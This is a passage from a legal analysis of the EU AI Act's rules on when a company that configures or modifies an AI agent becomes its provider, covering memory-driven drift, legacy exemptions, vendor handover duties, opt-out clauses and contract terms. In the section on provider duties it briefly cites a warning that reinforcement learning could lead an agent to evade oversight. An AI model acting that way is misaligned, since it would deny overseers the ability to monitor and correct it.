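Under these proposals, routine updates would normally stay outside the rule, so that companies are not deterred from improving their systems by fear of a new assessment. Many small updates could still add up to an unassessed system, so Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check of their combined effect, but warns that this would add to compliance costs. The check seems worth the cost for agents, because a bank might edit an agent's prompts every week and add a tool every month. It would work only if the bank compared the current agent with the version the vendor assessed, because comparing it with last month's version would miss gradual change. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series, and they would benefit from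 a lenient threshold. The paper attributes its views to Schnurr alone.

Assessing each system separately can also miss risks that arise from their interaction. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses a system that scores patients' risk before surgery, and other vendors' systems use the score to advise on anaesthesia and to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system under a change plan it declared in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the other systems may now receive scores outside the range for which their vendors validated them. A credit agent that relies on another company's fraud score has the same weakness, and the paper leaves open who would be responsible.

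The Act's treatment of live testing is also unsettled. A vendor might, for example, send a tenth of loan applications to a new version of its agent to compare results. Schnurr notes that such a test could count either as development or as the release of a modified system. The Act exempts development before release but not testing in real-world conditions, for which Article 60 sets out a supervised procedure. The development exemption therefore may not cover a vendor that lets the new version influence real loans.

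### Behaviour that shifts without anyone changing it

An agent with memory can change even if nobody alters its model, prompt or tools. Suppose the credit agent keeps notes on past cases and consults them for new ones. Loan officers often overrule its favourable scores for applicants on temporary contracts. The agent records this, and six months later it gives all such applicants lower scores.

Article 3(23) requires a change to the system but not that a person made it, so this drift can amount to a substantial modification. But Article 25(1)(b) applies only to a company that "makes" a substantial modification. The officers used the agent as the vendor designed it, so the vendor probably remains the provider and must carry out any new assessment. The bank would probably become the provider if it fed the agent selected cases to teach it a new lending policy, because it would then be changing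 the system deliberately.

The vendor's main protection is the allowance for planned changes. Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which is broad enough to include memory. The vendor could allow the memory to hold document formats but no judgements about borrowers, run the agent each month on the same thousand test files, and reset the memory if the results fall outside a stated range. Changes that keep the results within that range would be planned, while any others would be unplanned and could require a new assessment.

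Nannini and colleagues treat the boundary between anticipated adaptation and substantial modification as one of the main compliance problems specific to agents. They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. Article 12 supports this conclusion because it requires logs that help identify situations that may result in a substantial modification, and a vendor that cannot trace drift cannot provide them. The vendor also cannot show that the agent has stayed within its planned limits or that, as Article 15 requires, its accuracy is consistent over its lifetime.

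The number of agents this rules out depends on what "untraceable" means. Many agents store their memory as text or database entries, so a vendor can save the memory behind each decision, compare versions and restore an earlier one. Explaining why one note changed one score is much harder. If traceability required that explanation, many agents built on large language models would fail even without memory. A careful vendor can already achieve traceability if it means recording the agent's state and regularly measuring its results. Article 12 fits this second reading better because it requires records of events, not a causal account of every output. Nannini and colleagues' conclusion is therefore sound for agents that keep no such records, but it does not exclude all agents with memory. It is most worrying for agents that rely on other companies' agents, because no single company may hold the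 full record.

### Agents released before the high-risk rules apply

Article 111(2), as amended by the Digital Omnibus, exempts systems released before the high-risk rules apply. The exemption protects all "operators", including providers, deployers and distributors, until the system's design changes significantly. A bank that only puts its name on such an older agent in 2028 should therefore not become its provider, because a new name does not change the design.

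A significant design change is not necessarily a substantial modification. An older agent may never have had a conformity assessment, so it may have no list of planned changes to check against. The natural comparison is with the agent's design when the rules start to apply. Replacing the underlying model or removing a built-in approval step would probably count as a significant change. Drift in behavior caused by the agent's memory probably would not, because the agent is still adapting as its vendor designed it to.

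Recital 39 of the Omnibus requires "the provider" to comply in full after a significant design change, but does not address changes by a customer. If the bank replaces the model in its older agent in 2028, it would be more sensible to treat the bank as the provider under Article 25(1)(b), since making the vendor answer for the bank's change would be unfair. However, the definition of substantial modification fits awkwardly when there was no initial assessment. To avoid becoming the provider, the bank could ask the vendor to make the change and assess the new version.

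The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, even if their design has not changed. An agent that assesses housing benefit claims must therefore comply with the high-risk rules by that date, whereas a private bank's credit agent can stay outside them until its design changes significantly.

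## What the new provider must do and what the initial provider must hand over

An employer that sets up a general office agent to rank CVs on an ongoing basis, against the vendor's stated limits, becomes the provider of a high-risk system. From 2 December 2027, it will have the same duties as a company that built a recruitment product from scratch, even though the vendor wrote most of the software and a third company may have trained the model.

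### The provider's duties in working order

Article 16 lists most of these duties. Articles 72 and 73 set out the monitoring and incident reporting duties, which also apply to the employer because Article 25(1) treats it as a provider for the purposes of the whole Act.

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) proposes what suppliers might share for each of six of the duties. The table draws on those proposals and extends them to the remaining duties.

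| Duty | What the employer can do alone | What it needs from the vendor or model company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Work out how a bad ranking could harm applicants and choose safeguards | Risks already found, measures taken, scope of earlier tests |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Check its own test files and any data it uses for fine-tuning | Content, quality and bias checks of the training data |
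| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Describe the purpose, prompts, connections and test results | Design of the platform and model |
| Logging (Articles 12 and 19) | Record the requests, tool calls and answers it can see | Logs from inside the platform or model |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Appoint and train reviewers, set approval steps | Working controls to stop the agent, known failure modes |
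| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Test the finished agent on its own vacancies | Causes of poor performance, vulnerabilities, patches |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Write and follow the procedures | Notice of changes |
| Conformity assessment and registration (Articles 43 and 49) | Carry out the check, sign the declaration, register the system | Evidence for the rows above |
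| Monitoring (Article 72) | Collect results and complaints | New risks, changes and updates |
| Incident reports (Article 73) | Report and investigate | Likely cause, similar incidents at other customers |

The employer can test the agent for bias itself by running old applications through it, changing only the names or ages, and comparing the rankings. Article 4a, which the European Union added through the Digital Omnibus, also lets a provider use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to find and correct bias. The use must be strictly necessary, synthetic or anonymised data must be inadequate, and the provider must delete the sensitive data afterwards. These tests can show that the agent ranks a group lower, but they often can't show why.

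Data governance is harder. Article 10 sets quality criteria for training, validation and test data if a system uses techniques that involve training models. For other systems, the criteria apply only to test data. An employer that only configures an agent could argue that it falls in the second group because it trains nothing. But the agent depends on a trained model, and Article 10 does not distinguish by who trained it. Schnurr proposes that suppliers that train models describe all three kinds of data where relevant. If authorities apply the criteria to all three, the employer cannot comply without information that only the model company holds.

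The Act's rules on keeping logs are less strict. Article 19 requires a provider to keep only the logs under its control, for at least six months, and Schnurr notes that a company using a model through an API typically cannot see the API provider's logs. The agent must still record the events that Article 12 requires, so the employer should itself save every request to the model and every answer.

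Nannini and colleagues want limits on an agent's privileges to be set outside the generative model. In that case, security depends on the platform's permission settings. They also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, could lead an agent to evade oversight. An employer can do little to check for this from outside.

The new provider depends less on others for the formal steps. For recruitment and credit scoring, it carries out the conformity assessment itself, then signs an EU declaration of conformity, applies the CE marking and registers the system in the EU database. It must keep the documentation for ten years. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", use a simplified form for technical documentation. It also requires the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template,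 by 2 September 2027, only three months before the rules apply.

A provider generally has at most 15 days after learning of a serious incident to report it. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a discriminatory ranking could qualify. Article 73 does not require suppliers to help with the investigation, and the deadline leaves little time to negotiate their help.

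A provider that breaches Article 16 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

### The handover duty and its 2026 amendment

When one of the Article 25 triggers applies, the vendor stops being the provider of "that specific AI system", though it remains the provider of the agent it sells to everyone else. In return, Article 25(2) requires it to cooperate closely with the new provider and to supply the information, technical access and other help that the new provider needs, particularly for the conformity assessment. That much was already in the 2024 text. The amended version on the European Commission's site adds that, where relevant, the vendor must:

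- make available technical documentation "sufficient to assess compliance" with Article 16
- tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes
- give it targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The Commission had not proposed this change. Nearly the same list appears in the amendments that the European Parliament adopted in March, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Parliament also wanted the duty to cover companies whose general-purpose models are part of high-risk systems. The final Article 25(2) leaves those companies out, but in what looks like a compromise, Article 25(4) now expressly mentions AI models among the supplies that need a written agreement.

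None of the Omnibus's 47 recitals explains the amendment. Recital 2 refers generally to clarifying the rules without reducing protection, and the new list does make it easier for a new provider to specify what the initial provider must hand over.

The Act is less clear about how much work the vendor must do. A vendor that never intended its office agent for recruitment will not have written the technical file that a high-risk system needs. "Making available" suggests handing over existing documents, but "sufficient" suggests that those documents may not be enough if they lack detail. The best reading is probably that the vendor need not write the employer's file but must supply the facts about its own product that the employer cannot reasonably find out. Article 25(5) protects trade secrets, so the employer should expect test summaries and supervised access more often than source code.

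The employer has to ask for this help. Schnurr's paper on evolving systems finds no direct duty for a company to tell the original provider that it has modified a system, and a vendor with thousands of API customers may never notice the change.

Enforcement may also be weak. In the 2024 text of Article 99, the breaches that carry the €15 million maximum fine include breaches of Article 16 but not Article 25. Any penalty for a vendor that withholds documents would therefore have to come from national rules.

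### The opt-out leaves the builder without documents

Under the text on the European Commission's site, the vendor owes none of this help if it has "clearly specified" that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. In the 2024 text, this opt-out clause mentioned only the duty to hand over documentation. The amended clause also mentions the duty to cooperate, so a vendor that opts out can now more easily refuse to answer questions or allow tests. Parliament's version had kept the old wording. The change is hard to reconcile with the aim of not reducing protection.

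Read literally, the opt-out goes further. It excludes all of "this paragraph", including the rule that ends the vendor's status as provider. A vendor that forbade high-risk use would then remain a provider alongside the employer, while a vendor that said nothing would no longer be one. Legislators can hardly have intended to punish the more careful vendor. The rest of the sentence refers only to cooperation and documents, so the opt-out should be limited to those.

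The opt-out nearly cancels the handover duty for general agents. The exclusion that keeps a platform out of the high-risk class will almost always satisfy the opt-out too. Without that exclusion, the vendor itself is probably the provider. The employer therefore tends to become the provider in cases where the vendor owes it nothing under Article 25(2).

The duty still applies in two other situations. In the first, a vendor sells an agent solely for matching invoices and never mentions high-risk uses, and a customer then uses it to assess borrowers. The narrow purpose keeps the vendor's product out of the high-risk class, but the vendor has not specified that the agent must not be changed into a high-risk system. In the second, a customer substantially modifies an agent that is already high-risk. The vendor cannot sensibly forbid customers to make the agent high-risk when it already is, so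 a bank that modifies a credit-scoring agent should get the documents.

Schnurr adds that the Act does not specify where a vendor must state the restriction or whether the vendor must support it with technical safeguards. A filter that blocks requests to rank CVs would be good evidence that the vendor meant the restriction. But the Act requires only a clear specification, and a vendor's failure to block every high-risk request should not by itself invalidate the opt-out.

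### Whether Article 25(4) fills the gap

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. It covers suppliers of AI systems, models, tools, services, components and processes, and contains no opt-out.

This helps most when the builder has developed its own agent. Such a builder is the provider directly under Article 3(3), so it has no "initial provider" and Article 25(2) never applies. Its claim to help from the model company rests on Article 25(4), regardless of the model company's terms on high-risk use. Oddly, a company that codes its own recruitment agent may therefore have a stronger claim to help than one that configures a finished platform.

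The text supports arguments both for and against applying Article 25(4) to the vendor of the employer's configured platform. The vendor does supply an AI system used in a high-risk system, and the legislators amended both Article 25(2) and Article 25(4) in 2026 without adding an opt-out to Article 25(4). However, the vendor's product has become the high-risk system rather than a part of one, and Article 25(2) deals specifically with that case. Its opt-out would achieve very little if Article 25(4) applied as well. This argument against applying Article 25(4) seems stronger where the employer has only changed settings. It weakens as the employer adds its own software and the platform starts to look like a component.

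Schnurr proposes letting suppliers rule out high-risk use under Article 25(4) too, and limiting the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. A supplier that knew of the use and accepted it could not rely on its disclaimer. If an agent happens to call a search engine while running, the proposal would protect the search engine's operator, who may not know that the agent exists. But it would add an exception to Article 25(4) that the legislators did not include, and it would leave more builders without documents.

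Even a willing vendor may lack the information the employer needs. If the vendor rents its model from another company, the employer has no contract with that company. Schnurr suggests that each supplier obtain the necessary information from the one before it and pass it on. Article 25(4) covers only agreements with the high-risk provider, so exchanges between earlier suppliers depend on ordinary contracts.

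Suppliers who publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence also need no agreement, unless what they publish is a general-purpose AI model. A builder therefore cannot demand help from the volunteers who maintain an open-source agent framework or email connector, and has to examine the code on its own. The developer of an openly licensed general-purpose model still needs an agreement, but a builder that only downloads the model may struggle to get more than the licence. The builder can at least stay on one version of the model and keep complete logs on its own servers.

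Outside the high-risk rules, Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build systems on them about the models' capabilities and limitations. This helps only partly, because open-source models are largely exempt unless they pose systemic risk, and general information about a model will not show how well an agent ranks nurses or warehouse staff.

The AI Office may publish free, voluntary model terms for these agreements. In June 2026, Schnurr was still recommending that it consider terms that specify how to share each kind of information.

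### Reading a vendor's terms

Whether a vendor has opted out depends on the exact wording of its terms. The four clauses below are examples, and each assumes that the vendor's advertising is consistent with those terms.

| Clause in the vendor's terms | Does it meet the opt-out? | Likely result for an employer that ranks applicants |
|---|---|---|
| "Customers may not use or adapt the agent for any high-risk purpose under the AI Act" | Yes | Employer is the provider and gets no help under Article 25(2) |
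| "No employment decisions without human review" | No | Vendor is probably the provider, because it permits ranking with review |
| "Customers are responsible for complying with the AI Act" | No | Vendor is probably the provider if it sells the agent for any task |
| "High-risk uses require our prior written approval" | Probably, until the vendor approves | Without approval, as in the first row; with approval, the vendor may be the provider |

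The second clause, the easiest to misread, sets a condition for high-risk use rather than restricting it. A ranking tool remains high-risk even with human review. The third clause would transfer the provider's duties by contract, which the Act allows only for rebranding. An employer should also keep a dated copy of the terms, since a vendor can change an online policy after the employer has set up its agent.

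Under the first clause, asking the vendor for documents also reveals that the employer has broken the vendor's terms, and the vendor may close the employer's account.

### What to settle before configuring the agent

The builder should first get written permission for the listed use. The vendor may hesitate because contracts count as evidence of the platform's intended purpose, so giving permission could make the vendor the high-risk provider. The vendor could accept that role and sell the builder a recruitment version. Alternatively, the builder could develop a separate system, with a contract that describes the platform as a component and lists the help the vendor must give under Article 25(4). An authority will not accept that description if the builder has only filled in a settings page.

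If the builder is to be the provider, the contract should cover at least:

- **Evidence:** test results, known failure modes and information about training data, before the builder starts its conformity assessment. For secrets the vendor will not disclose, Schnurr suggests that a trusted third party could check them.
- **Access:** a test environment that runs the same version as the live agent, and the logs that the builder cannot record itself.
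- **Changes:** a fixed model version where possible, and notice of updates early enough for the builder to repeat its tests.
- **Incidents:** a named contact and a deadline for answers of a few days, so that the builder can meet its own 15-day limit.
- **Upstream suppliers:** a promise that the vendor will obtain the same help from its model company.
- **Exit:** continued access to records after the contract ends, since the builder must keep its documentation for ten years.

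A small builder may be unable to negotiate these commitments with a large platform. Standard terms can serve as the written agreement if they contain the necessary commitments, so the builder can compare vendors by their terms. If no vendor offers enough evidence to complete the conformity assessment, the builder should either buy a recruitment agent whose vendor already accepts the provider's duties or limit its general agent to tasks such as scheduling interviews.
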